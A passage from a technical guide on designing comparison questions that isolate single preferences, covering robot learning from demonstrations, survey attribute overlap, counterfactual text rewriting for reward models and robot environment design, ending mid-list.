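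The language model's filter reduces the number of possible attribute sets, since eight attributes can form 256 sets and four can form only 16. It also keeps the robot from asking about attributes people ignore, such as the apple. But the filter relies on what most people care about, so it would remove the apple even for a user who wanted the robot to avoid it, and keep the laptop even for a user who did not mind the risk. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an attribute matters. The robot could do this by asking the user to compare two options that differ only in that attribute and allowing "about equal" as an answer.

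In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two attributes, then received up to five more. It generally learned faster when it asked about the attributes it had detected than when it asked about random ones. One exception was the cup's height above the table. The robot often handled this well from the start because demonstrations that respected the other three attributes also happened to keep the cup low.

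Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first showed what it had learned, or named the attribute it was uncertain about. The quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the attribute, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. People who watched the robot often misjudged which attribute it had failed to learn.

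Most of this benefit came from how the system used the new demonstrations. When the robot named an attribute, the system gave that attribute more importance in the new demonstrations and less in the old ones. Without this adjustment, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the attribute. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

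People also understood the request in different ways, since it named an attribute but didn't specify what information the robot needed about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and came closer than before. The standard deviation in laptop distance between participants was 0.137, compared with 0.062 when the robot gave no explanation.

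The study did not test whether the method can distinguish indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants that all four attributes mattered, and the robot always named the right one.

### Information about the target

Once the designer has a target, the score has to reflect it. Ordinary information gain counts information about any weight, whether or not the designer needs it. To count only information about the target, the designer can use

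information about the target = H(system's prediction) − average of H(prediction if the system knew the target weight)

The second term still includes uncertainty about the other weights, so a question scores badly if those weights could also explain the answer.

Suppose there are two attributes, each with a weight that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The first weight is the target. In one question, option A is higher than option B by 1 on both attributes. The table shows how each possible user would answer.

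| Target weight | Other weight | Gap in utility | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.119 |

The system predicts A with probability 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The users' uncertainty averages 0.76 bits, so the total information gain is 0.24 bits. If the target weight were known to be +1, the system would predict A with probability 0.690, the average of the first two rows. That prediction has an entropy of 0.89 bits, and by symmetry so does the prediction for −1. The answer therefore gives only 0.11 bits about the target weight, and the remaining 0.13 bits are about the other weight.

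The next table compares this question with an isolating question, in which only the first attribute differs.

| Size of each difference | Attributes that differ | Total information (bits) | Information about the target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target only | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Both | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Target only | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Both | 0.49 | 0.19 |

When the differences are below about 1.8, ordinary information gain is higher for the question that varies both attributes, even though the isolating question reveals more about the target. Above that, the isolating question scores higher on both measures.

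A question that varies both attributes can never give more than 0.5 bits in total, or 0.19 bits about the target, because half the possible users have weights with opposite signs. For those users, the two attributes cancel out and the answer is a coin toss, however large the differences are. An isolating question, which varies only the target attribute, approaches 1 bit as the difference grows, if people answer questions with large differences as reliably as the logistic model assumes.

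An isolating question does not always give the most information about the target. Suppose earlier confounded answers have led the system to conclude that the two weights add up to zero, so one is +1 and the other is −1. A question in which A is higher by 1 on the first attribute and lower by 1 on the second now has a gap of 2 or −2. It gives 0.47 bits about the target, while the isolating question still gives 0.16. The targeted score would therefore pick the question that varies both attributes, which is the right choice if the earlier conclusion is correct. But if the user likes both attributes equally, the gap is zero, and the system would treat a random answer as strong evidence. A designer who doubts the earlier data should therefore use the isolating question.

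Changing the prior can have much the same effect as changing the score. If the prior fixes the other weight at +1, all the information in an answer concerns the target. Ordinary information gain then ranks the isolating question first even at a difference of 1, with 0.16 bits against 0.13. At a difference of 3, the figures are 0.72 and 0.30 bits.

### A prior in three parts

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu, changes the prior instead of the score. The robot again starts with imperfect demonstrations and detects which attributes it learned poorly from them. It then asks comparison questions instead of requesting new demonstrations from someone who has already struggled to give them.

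The system first estimates the weights from the demonstrations in the usual way and summarises the posterior as a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution). It then divides the attributes into three groups and changes the prior for each:

| Group | Centre of the new prior | Spread of the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Estimate from the demonstrations | Same as in the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | Zero | Flat, so the prior favours no value |
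| Irrelevant | Zero | Narrow |

The prior for an irrelevant attribute depends on how often the language model labels it irrelevant. The system asks the model ten times whether the attribute matters, then sets the prior's precision (1 divided by the variance) to the share of "irrelevant" answers times the median precision of the well-taught weights. If the median is 40 and nine of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the precision is 36, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17. If most of the answers are that the attribute matters, it does not belong in this group.

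The flat prior is important because the demonstrations may have produced a confident but wrong estimate. Suppose the summary assistant assigns 95% probability to the user's weight for sources being 0.25, when it is actually 1.25. The user would have to pick the summary with sources ten times in a row before the assistant considered the correct weight more likely. If the assistant had started from even odds, the same ten answers would have made it 95% certain of the correct weight.

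After this change, most of the system's uncertainty is about the poorly taught attributes. It can then choose questions by ordinary information gain, which tends to favour pairs of movements that differ in those attributes, though they may also differ in others.

### Telling the person what to attend to

The robot can also tell the person which attribute it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it when comparing the two movements. Suppose one movement keeps the cup upright but passes 10 centimetres from a person, and the other tilts the cup slightly but stays 40 centimetres away. If the robot asks about distance, the person answering should judge only the distance.

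The system then leaves every other attribute out of the choice model:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × sum of weight × difference over the named attributes))

Here, β is how consistently the person chooses. If the robot names one attribute, the formula has the same form as for a one-attribute contrast, even though the movements differ in other ways. As with contextual feature queries, this works only if people can ignore the other attributes. If a person still minds the tilt, the system wrongly treats their answer as a preference about distance.

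### Ten methods compared

*Asking Smarter Questions* compares ten methods in two simulated scenes. In one, a robot arm carries a utensil near a stove and a person. In the other, it carries a coffee cup near a laptop and a person. Each scene has four relevant attributes and four irrelevant ones. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant attributes, then answered comparison questions.

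| Method | Prior and choice of questions | Cue about what to attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior | Three-part prior, information gain | None |
| Informed prior with explanation | The same | Attributes detected as poorly taught |
| Oracle prior | Three-part prior with the truly neglected attributes | None |
| Oracle prior with explanation | The same | Truly neglected attributes |
| Extra-only prior | Corrects only the irrelevant attributes | None |
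| Standard | Uncorrected demonstrations, information gain | None |
| Standard with explanation | The same | Truly neglected attributes |
| Targeted | Uncorrected demonstrations, information about the detected attributes only | None |
| Gaussian approximation | Standard, with a Gaussian summary of the demonstrations | None |
| Random | Random questions | None |

The researchers scored each method by the true quality of the 20 movements that its estimated weights ranked highest. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected attributes, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the neglected attributes were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

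The extra-only prior did better than the standard method but worse than the informed prior. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding the misleading estimates for the neglected attributes. The Gaussian summary did not cause the gain, because using it alone made the standard method worse.

The targeted method uses the same kind of score as the two-weight example, but it learned more slowly than the informed prior, probably because it kept the uncorrected estimates. If the demonstrations suggest with near certainty that distance does not matter, there is little uncertainty about distance for the score to measure. None of the ten methods combined the targeted score with the corrected prior, so the comparison does not show that the score itself is poor, but it does suggest that a designer should correct a misleading prior before changing the score.

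The researchers also ran the learned behaviour on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method brought the knife much closer to it than the informed prior did. When they neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods shown, including random questions, looked similar. The available movements varied widely in blade direction, so almost any pair taught the robot something about it. Movements that stayed away from both the cat and the stove were rarer, so the robot had fewer useful questions to ask about how to balance the two.

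### Results with 12 people

Twelve people each answered questions about the coffee task under all four combinations of two priors (standard and informed) and two ways of asking (with and without the explanation). Each person answered ten questions about each of two neglected attributes, the distance to the laptop and the distance to the person.

The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned behaviour significantly (p < 0.001). They helped about equally when used alone, and each worked better when combined with the other.

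Participants also found the questions easier and understood their purpose better when they had the explanation. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 17 with the explanation and 25 without it. They did not significantly prefer any of the four versions, and some disliked focusing on a single attribute. One was unsure "how much to prioritize" that attribute over the others.

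The study shows that people can follow such a cue well enough for it to help. But the researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected attributes, so they did not measure how errors in detecting those attributes would affect the results. Participants also knew the four goals in advance, and the score measured how well the robot learned those goals. People who had to work out their own preferences might answer less consistently.

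Answering comparison questions was physically much easier than giving demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand of the questions at 3.8 out of 100. In the earlier study, different participants guided a robot arm by hand and rated the physical demand at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

### Why learning with the cue stalls

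In the simulations, the explanation helped at first but could hurt performance later. When the demonstrations had neglected one attribute, the two versions of the three-part prior with an explanation performed best after a few questions and then got worse. The standard method stopped improving at a lower level with an explanation than without one.

This happens because the answers give no information about how to balance the named attribute against the others. The system limits the length of the whole weight vector to 1, so when the estimate for one attribute grows, the others have to shrink. Suppose four attributes each have a true weight of 0.5. If repeated questions about distance push its estimate up to 0.9, the other three can be no larger than about 0.25 each. The robot would then treat distance as more than three times as important as keeping the cup upright, even though the two matter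 equally.

The decline did not appear when the demonstrations had neglected two attributes, perhaps because the answers then also showed how to balance the two. The standard method had also learned false weights for irrelevant attributes from the demonstrations, and answers about distance could not correct them.

The researchers suggest that the robot should name more attributes as it becomes surer of the first one, but have not tested this. The simplest remedy is to stop using the cue once the direction of the preference is clear. Questions that trade off the target against a well-taught attribute can then establish the exchange rate between the two.

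### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the system wrongly decides that it learned an attribute poorly from the demonstrations, it discards a good estimate. In the coffee scene, it sometimes made this mistake with the height above the table. The informed prior then started with worse behaviour than the oracle prior and caught up only after the answers had replaced the lost information.

If the system wrongly treats a weight as settled, it asks few questions about it, so a misleading estimate can persist for a long time. Wrongly classifying a relevant attribute as irrelevant may be worse, because the prior then holds its weight near zero. If the robot also tells the person to focus on something else, the choice model leaves out the attribute, and no answer can correct the mistake.

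These mistakes are not equally harmful, so a designer who is unsure about an attribute should usually treat it as poorly taught. That may waste a few questions, but the answers can still correct the estimate. *Asking Smarter Questions* keeps the three groups fixed and leaves updating them to future work. In the meantime, a designer can occasionally ask, without a cue, a question whose options differ only in an attribute thought to be settled or irrelevant. If the answers contradict the diagnosis, the designer can move that attribute to the poorly taught group.

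## How many attributes should differ in one question

After choosing a target preference, the designer has to decide how much else may vary in the question. To learn about sources, the assistant could show two summaries that differ only in their sources, or two that also differ in length, wording, charts and layout. Questions with more differences can teach the system about more weights at once, but people answer them less reliably.

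### Four principles of choice design

Survey designers often judge a set of questions by its statistical efficiency, which is how precisely a given number of answers would determine the weights. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, weigh four principles against each other:

- Level balance: every level of an attribute appears equally often, so half the summaries have sources and half do not.
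- Orthogonality: the attributes vary independently of each other across the set, so no two are confounded.
- Minimal overlap: the two options in a question share as few levels as possible.
- Utility balance: the two options are about equally attractive.

Huber and Zwerina's own contribution was utility balance. They swapped and relabelled the levels in five existing designs to make the options closer in utility. They calculated that this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the weights they had assumed in advance were badly wrong.

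Level balance and orthogonality are properties of the whole set of questions, so a set of isolating questions can satisfy both. Minimal overlap conflicts with isolation because it means having as few zeros as possible in each question's difference vector. This suits a designer who wants to estimate every weight, since each zero is a missed chance to learn about one of them, but an isolating question needs a zero for every attribute except the target.

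Suppose the assistant wants to estimate all five weights and can ask 100 questions. If all five attributes differ in every question and vary independently across the set, all 100 answers help estimate each weight. If only one attribute differs in each question, only 20 answers help estimate each weight, so its standard error is about √5, or 2.2, times as large. This comparison assumes that the user answers both kinds of question equally reliably.

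Utility balance also conflicts with isolation. The options in a one-attribute contrast are equally attractive only if the user does not care about the attribute. A trade-off question can be balanced, but the user is then most likely to answer by chance. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study that compared utility-balanced, orthogonal and random sets of questions. The three gave similar weights, but answers to the balanced set were more random. In adaptive surveys, utility balance can also bias the estimates.

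### What overlap does to consistency

*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam et al., 2008) reports 44 experiments on two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. People answered less consistently when the questions were more statistically efficient. This held regardless of the number of attributes and remained statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences in taste. An efficient design is therefore less efficient in practice than its score indicates.

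In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested how much overlap helps by randomly assigning 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of an online survey. Each version asked 21 questions about which of two imaginary health states was better. The states came from the EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire with five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems.

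In three of the versions, the two options differed in only two of the five attributes. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight the attributes that differed or to mark worse health with darker shades of purple. In the table, a consistency of 1 is the average across the five versions.

| Attributes kept the same | Colour | Dropped out during the questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
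| None | None | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| None | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 |
| Three | None | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| Three | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 |
| Three | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 |

Overlap alone raised consistency by about a third and cut the dropout rate by 30%. Overlap combined with colour raised consistency by 64–67% and cut dropout by 40–47% compared with the plain version without overlap. Shades of purple alone kept more people in the survey but did not make their answers more consistent.

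For a system with one user, a more important result is that there was no warm-up period with overlap. Without overlap, people's first three answers were 17–20% less consistent than their average, as if they were still learning how to compare the options. A few poor answers at the start have little effect on a survey with 21 questions, but an assistant that asks only five may get most of its data from those first three answers.

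The consistency estimates assume that the five groups had the same average preferences, which random assignment makes plausible. When Jonker and colleagues relaxed this assumption, their conclusions did not change. They also found that overlap shifted some weight away from the attributes at the top and bottom of the list, which usually get the most attention.

The dropout figures may not carry over to other settings. The participants belonged to a commercial panel and received less than one euro each. In an earlier survey of an academic panel, which had 28 questions and used both overlap and colour, only 1% dropped out. People who are training their own assistant also have a reason to continue.

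### Attributes that people ignore

One reason people answer inconsistently is that they do not look at every attribute, which survey researchers call attribute non-attendance. A user comparing summaries on five attributes might look only at length and pick the shorter one each time. The assistant would then estimate a weight near zero for the other attributes, such as sources. It could not tell whether the user is indifferent to sources or skipped them to save effort.

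Overlap makes this shortcut harder to use. Kessels, Jones and Goos (2012), in *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments*, point out that when the dominant attribute is the same in both options, people have to choose by the others. If both summaries take six minutes, the user who always picks the shorter one needs another reason to choose.

Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, tested the effect of keeping some attributes the same within a question. They asked 1,432 Australians 21 questions each about EQ-5D-5L health states. They built the questions with four methods, each in one version that varied all five attributes and another that kept two the same. They fitted a model that groups people by which attributes appear to have influenced their choices and gives ignored attributes a weight of zero.

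| Method of building the questions | Considered all five: no overlap | Considered all five: two the same | Ignored all five: no overlap | Ignored all five: two the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 28.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| Ngene software | 24.6% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 22.9% |
| SAS software | 22.3% | 49.4% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Bayesian algorithm | 22.6% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 14.1% |

With overlap, the estimated share of people who considered every attribute rose for all four methods and more than doubled for two. But the share who seemed to ignore all the attributes and choose at random also rose for three of the four. It is unclear why, but overlap does not engage everyone.

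The model also doesn't reliably separate weak preferences from inattention. It gives an attribute the same weight for everyone who considers it, so it may classify someone who cares only slightly about pain as ignoring it. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that their estimates of non-attendance may be upper limits.

Other evidence suggests that the groups are at least partly real. People in the full-attendance group took a median of 6.3 minutes to make their choices, while those who seemed to ignore everything took 3.2 minutes. But when people in the second group answered a follow-up question, 56% said they had considered the whole description, so either the model misclassified many of them or their answers were unreliable.

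People can also answer consistently without answering carefully. Someone who always picks the shortest summary is consistent, but their choices reveal nothing about their preferences on the other attributes. In surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people for whom a single list of attribute weights could predict every choice. These people were more common when the options differed in more attributes, even after the researchers accounted for how often random answers would produce the same pattern. They may have had clear preferences, or they may have used a simple rule to avoid a complicated comparison.

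### A break-even estimate

Overlap removes information from a question but makes the answer more reliable. A rough, idealised calculation can show which effect is larger. Suppose that the information in each answer is proportional to

score = number of attributes that differ × consistency²

The number of attributes comes from a formula that Kessels and colleagues use for the best possible design when all options are equally attractive. Consistency is squared because making people 1.3 times as consistent changes their choices in the same way as making every difference 1.3 times as large, and Fisher information grows with the square of the difference.

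The table uses rounded figures from the experiment by Jonker and colleagues, with the consistency of the plain version without overlap set to 1.

| Attributes that differ | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 5 |
| Two, without colour | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Two, with colour | 1.6 | 5.1 |

Without colour, the gain in consistency makes up for only part of the information lost by having fewer differences. With colour, a question with two differences teaches the system about as much as one with five. In general, reducing the number of differences from m to k leaves a question equally informative when consistency rises by a factor of √(m/k). That factor is 1.29 for going from five differences to three, 1.58 for five to two, and 2.24 for five to one.

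The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Utilities add up, and the differences in each attribute matter about equally to the person.
- The attributes vary independently across the set of questions.
- The two answers to each question are about equally likely.
- The gain in consistency is the same in the designer's own setting as in the health survey.

The assumption of equally likely answers is less restrictive than it looks, because two effects roughly cancel out near the break-even point. Questions with five differences often have larger utility gaps, which makes the answers more predictable and less informative, but higher consistency also makes answers more predictable.

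The score also doesn't account for dropout. In the Dutch survey, 5–7% more people finished the questions in the versions with overlap, so counting dropout would raise those versions' scores by the same percentage.

The calculation may also overstate the efficiency lost to overlap. Kessels and colleagues worked out the loss for a survey with six attributes and 15 questions, using a range of plausible weights instead of assuming that all options are equally attractive. Holding one attribute constant in each question, and rotating which one, reduced efficiency by about 10%. Holding two constant reduced it by about 20%. The simple score predicts losses of 17% and 33%. Part of the gap arises because their most efficient unrestricted design already held one attribute constant in seven of the 15 questions.

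The best amount of overlap is still unknown. Jonker and colleagues tested only two designs, one with no overlap and one with overlap in three of five attributes. They suspect that an intermediate amount would need the fewest respondents, partly because an earlier study with minimal overlap found little effect on consistency.

### When only one weight matters

The score counts information about all five weights. If the assistant is learning only the weight for sources, differences in the other four attributes add nothing to the count. A question in which sources differ then scores the square of the consistency, which is 1 with five differences, 1.7 with two differences and no colour, and 2.6 with two differences and colour. Overlap no longer loses any information that counts, so any gain in consistency makes overlap the better choice.

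These figures still make the question with five differences look better than it is, because they are calculated as if the other four weights were known. In the earlier example with two unknown weights, varying the second attribute reduced the information about the target even though the simulated person was no less consistent.

A question for estimating a single weight therefore works best when its options differ in one attribute, as long as people answer it at least as consistently as a question whose options differ in two. This seems likely, since there is less to compare, but neither Jonker and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested it.

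### Rotating the attributes that differ

A designer who wants all the weights can still keep each question simple by letting only a few attributes differ at a time and changing which ones differ from question to question. Kessels and colleagues call such questions partial profiles and trace the idea to a 1974 paper by Paul Green. They describe a survey about the statistics program JMP, in which customers compared two versions of a results page. The page had seven attributes, such as the background colour and the frame around the graph, and three of them differed in each question.

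The designer decides which attributes will differ in each question, then chooses their levels. With seven attributes and three differences per question, seven questions are enough for a balanced plan in which every attribute differs three times and every pair of attributes differs together exactly once. When no perfectly balanced plan exists, a computer can search for the closest one.

When attributes have different numbers of levels, a search that optimizes efficiency alone tends to hold constant only those with few levels. In the example with six attributes, this reduced the efficiency loss from holding two constant to about 10%. But the attribute with five levels then differed in every question, so someone who cared only about that attribute could have used it to answer all 15. Kessels and colleagues recommend holding each attribute constant in some of the questions, unless the designer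 knows that the attributes that always differ are not dominant.

Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does context matter?*, used a similar plan to study how 5,371 people in Australia, Ireland and the UK valued health at the end of life. Each question offered two EQ-5D-5L health states and immediate death. The researchers built the pairs of health states as follows:

1. They listed all 3,000 pairs of three-attribute descriptions in which one option is better on two attributes and the other is better on the third. Neither option in such a pair dominates.
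2. They drew 1,000 random sets of 18 pairs and kept the most efficient set.
3. They turned each pair into ten questions, one for each way of choosing three of the five health attributes to differ.
4. They gave the remaining two attributes the same level in both options, using the three middle levels in every combination.

The resulting 180 questions were 92.1% as efficient as the best possible set in which every question keeps two attributes the same and has no dominant option. The rotation put little burden on each person because the researchers could divide the questions among thousands of people. A system with one user needs a shorter rotation or fewer target weights.

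### Showing an attribute as equal or leaving it out

The designer can tell the user that both summaries take six minutes to read, or not mention reading time. If people assume that unmentioned attributes are equal, both versions of the question have the same difference vector and should get the same answers.

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) makes this assumption for "partial comparison" queries. The system asks whether someone prefers comedy or drama, rather than which of two particular films they prefer. The choice model leaves out every attribute the question does not mention, as in the earlier example of a robot that named the attribute to judge.

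Partial comparisons spare people from reading descriptions of two cars with dozens of attributes, and let them answer questions about films they have not seen. In a test with 100 descriptive tags for films, the method found single-tag questions that were nearly as useful for making recommendations as the best ones available. However, the test used simulated users, who never guessed at missing information.

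Real people may make assumptions about attributes that a question doesn't mention. Suppose the assistant asks the running user whether they want sources, without mentioning length, and the user assumes that a summary with sources takes three minutes longer. The difference in utility falls from 1.25 to 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, and the chance that they choose sources falls from 78% to 62%. The assistant would eventually conclude that the weight for sources is 0.5. If the user assumed six extra minutes, the difference would be −0.25, and the assistant would conclude that they dislike sources.

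Collecting more answers to the same question would not correct this error, because the user is weighing a trade-off between attributes while the assistant interprets the answer as a preference about only one. Stating that both summaries take six minutes to read removes the need to guess their length. It also fixes the length at which the user judges sources, which matters if the value of sources depends on length.

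Showing every attribute makes a question longer, but highlighting the differences helps people find them. In the Dutch survey, highlighting worked almost as well as the shades of purple. It can also be used more widely, since shades need levels that run from better to worse. But highlighting slightly changed the estimated weights, giving less importance to moderate health problems and more to severe ones. A designer who adds highlighting should use it in every question, so that a change in format is not mistaken for a change in preference.

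An attribute is safe to leave out when people have no reason to connect it with the one in the question. For example, when an assistant asks whether a summary should include sources, it can leave out the font, since few users would expect sources to change it. It should state the length, because most users would expect a summary with sources to be longer. The designer can't leave any attribute out when the options are complete texts, images or robot movements, because people see the whole option.

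### A rule of choice

A question should vary only as many attributes as its target requires. To estimate the sign or size of one weight, the designer needs to vary only one attribute, even when repeating the comparison with the other attributes fixed at different values. Estimating the exchange rate between two attributes requires varying both.

When the goal is to estimate the whole list of weights, a sensible starting point is to vary two or three attributes per question and rotate which ones differ. More differences make sense for a large survey of motivated people who know the subject well. A designer can test this in a pilot by giving half the participants questions with five differences and the other half questions with two. If the second group is more than about 1.6 times as consistent, two differences are better. If the gain is smaller, the designer has to decide whether lower dropout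 and fewer ignored attributes are worth the precision lost by using two.

With a single user, a pilot would use up the questions it is meant to improve. An assistant that can ask ten questions should therefore choose one or two target preferences. If it does not know whether the user likes sources, it should begin with a question in which only sources differ, and then ask questions that trade sources against reading time. It should keep wording, charts and layout the same throughout, even though it will then learn nothing about the user's preferences for them.

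## Making options that differ only where intended

To isolate one attribute, a designer has to produce two options that differ only in that attribute. In a table of attributes, this means changing "no sources" to "sources" and leaving the other cells alone. A text, an image or a robot's path has no separate cells, so changing one attribute often changes others.

Suppose the assistant adds a source list to a six-minute summary, and the list takes a minute to read. The planned difference vector was (0, +1, 0), but the real one is (+1, +1, 0). The utility gap for the user in our running example is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.0, so they pick the summary with sources 73% of the time instead of 78%. If the assistant assumes the summaries differ only in sources, it will eventually settle on a sources weight of 1.0 instead of 1.25. The same kind of error occurs when a user guesses at an unstated reading time.

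### Rewriting one attribute of a text

The usual way to make such a pair is to have a language model rewrite a text with one attribute changed. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, because the second shows what the first would be like if only that attribute were different. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to find out what reward models respond to. They told GPT-4o to change the attribute and "change *nothing* else", but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. When they asked it to lengthen a casual forum post about video games, it also made the post more formal.

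Other properties change for several reasons. A language model tends to write clean, well-formatted text whatever it is asked to write. It has also learned from texts in which certain attributes occur together. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal state to change the gender of people in generated biographies. This also changed some of the people's professions. Sometimes the intended change requires another, as when adding a source list makes the text longer.

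An attribute may also make no sense for a particular text. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got one about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

Edits are cleanest when the attribute appears in only one place. In the maths problems used by *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the attribute was a single sentence stating an opinion, so the researchers could replace or remove it exactly. Changing the gender of a person in a biography meant finding every pronoun, title and first name, including names inside e-mail addresses. The summary assistant should therefore list its sources at the end, where it can delete them without changing the rest, instead of mentioning them throughout the text.

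### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues found a way to cancel many of the side effects of rewriting. The language model rewrites the text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. The researchers compare the two rewrites and discard the original. If the model fixes typos every time it rewrites, neither version has typos, so typos don't affect the comparison.

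They tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the rewrite scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewrites moved away from zero as typos increased.

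The method is reliable if the side effects are the same in both directions and do not change how much the target attribute matters. The source list breaks the first condition, because adding it takes an extra minute and removing it saves one. Suppose the original summary has technical wording and the language model also rewrites it in plain language.

| Version | Minutes | Sources | Wording | Utility |
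|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | No | Technical | −1.5 |
| First rewrite | 7 | Yes | Plain | 0 |
| Second rewrite | 6 | No | Plain | −1.0 |

The first rewrite beats the original by 1.5, which overstates the true value of sources, 1.25. It beats the second rewrite by 1.0, which is too low because the comparison cancels the effect of the changed wording but still includes the extra minute of reading. The assistant therefore has to account for reading time separately.

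Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people double-rewritten pairs for five attributes, including length and jargon, with 100 pairs per attribute and three judgements per pair. Among the jargon pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority favoured the version with more jargon only 21% of the time. In a sample of ordinary training data, when only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54% of the time.

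One explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise, which people do want. The researchers suggest another explanation, that an attribute is easier to notice when it is isolated. If so, comparing options that differ only in that attribute could exaggerate how much people care about it in everyday use. The two datasets also came from different people and prompts, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

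Even these pairs sometimes differed in more than the intended attribute. In the paper's example of a length edit, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions cortisol levels and 30 minutes of daily jogging. Someone who prefers the short version may dislike the long version's length or its vocabulary.

### What carries over from training reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses one-attribute edits on a much larger scale. Its method, Crome, trains reward models and does not question users. It starts with about 60,000 comparisons and works as follows:

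1. A language model lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It rewrites the worse answer in a comparison to improve one of these attributes, or the better answer to make one of them worse. The system labels the improved or undamaged version as the preferred one.
3. The system also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question to each pair, and labels the two answers as tied.
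4. It discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly with confidence, then trains on the rest together with the original data.

The third step deals with leakage. An edit meant to make an answer clearer might also add bullet points. If both versions are then paired with an unrelated question, such as one about the capital of Peru, neither answers it, and the reward model learns from the tie not to reward bullet points alone. The researchers did not have to list the irrelevant attributes or edit them directly. They had also tried paraphrasing answers to vary only the style, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

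The table compares the percentage of correct judgements for three reward models built on the same language model. The second used an earlier method that adds mismatched questions and answers without editing individual attributes.

| Test | Ordinary training | Earlier method | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons like the original data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, a general test | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
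| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench, the same test with superficial changes | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome had no advantage on familiar comparisons, and its largest gains were on safety questions and reworded texts. This is the expected pattern if the edited pairs separated attributes that occur together in the original data. With a different type of reward model, the gain over the earlier method on RewardBench was only 2.0 points, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3 points. Models trained on the one-attribute edits alone did worse than those also trained on tied pairs.

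A designer writing questions for users can reuse Crome's editing step but not its labels. Those labels are based on the assumption that a more accurate answer is better, whereas the summary assistant asks to find out whether the user wants sources. Crome's results also do not show that every pair differed only where intended, because training on roughly 200,000 pairs can tolerate some bad edits, while an assistant with five questions needs to check every one.

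One check for unintended differences, based on the tied pairs, is to have the language model rewrite a summary twice without asking for any change in the target, then show both versions to test readers. If the readers consistently prefer one, the rewriting itself introduces a difference that matters to them.

### Designing a robot's surroundings

A robot's path is even harder to edit, because the surroundings limit which paths exist. Suppose a delivery robot is learning whether a customer minds it driving over grass, and the only shortcut crosses a lawn. Every route that avoids grass is also longer, so grass and route length are confounded on this map. In a simulation, the robot can replace the lawn with gravel, or put grass on a different street, and ask about the edited map instead.

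This is the idea behind CRED, which Tung and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study of delivery robots. It searches for the surroundings and the pair of paths together:

1. The computer proposes a setting, such as a surface for each street. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that predicts how good an untried setting will be from the ones it has tried.
2. It draws possible weight lists from the posterior and keeps a few that are very different from each other.
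3. It finds the best path in this setting for each of these lists, as if that list described the customer.
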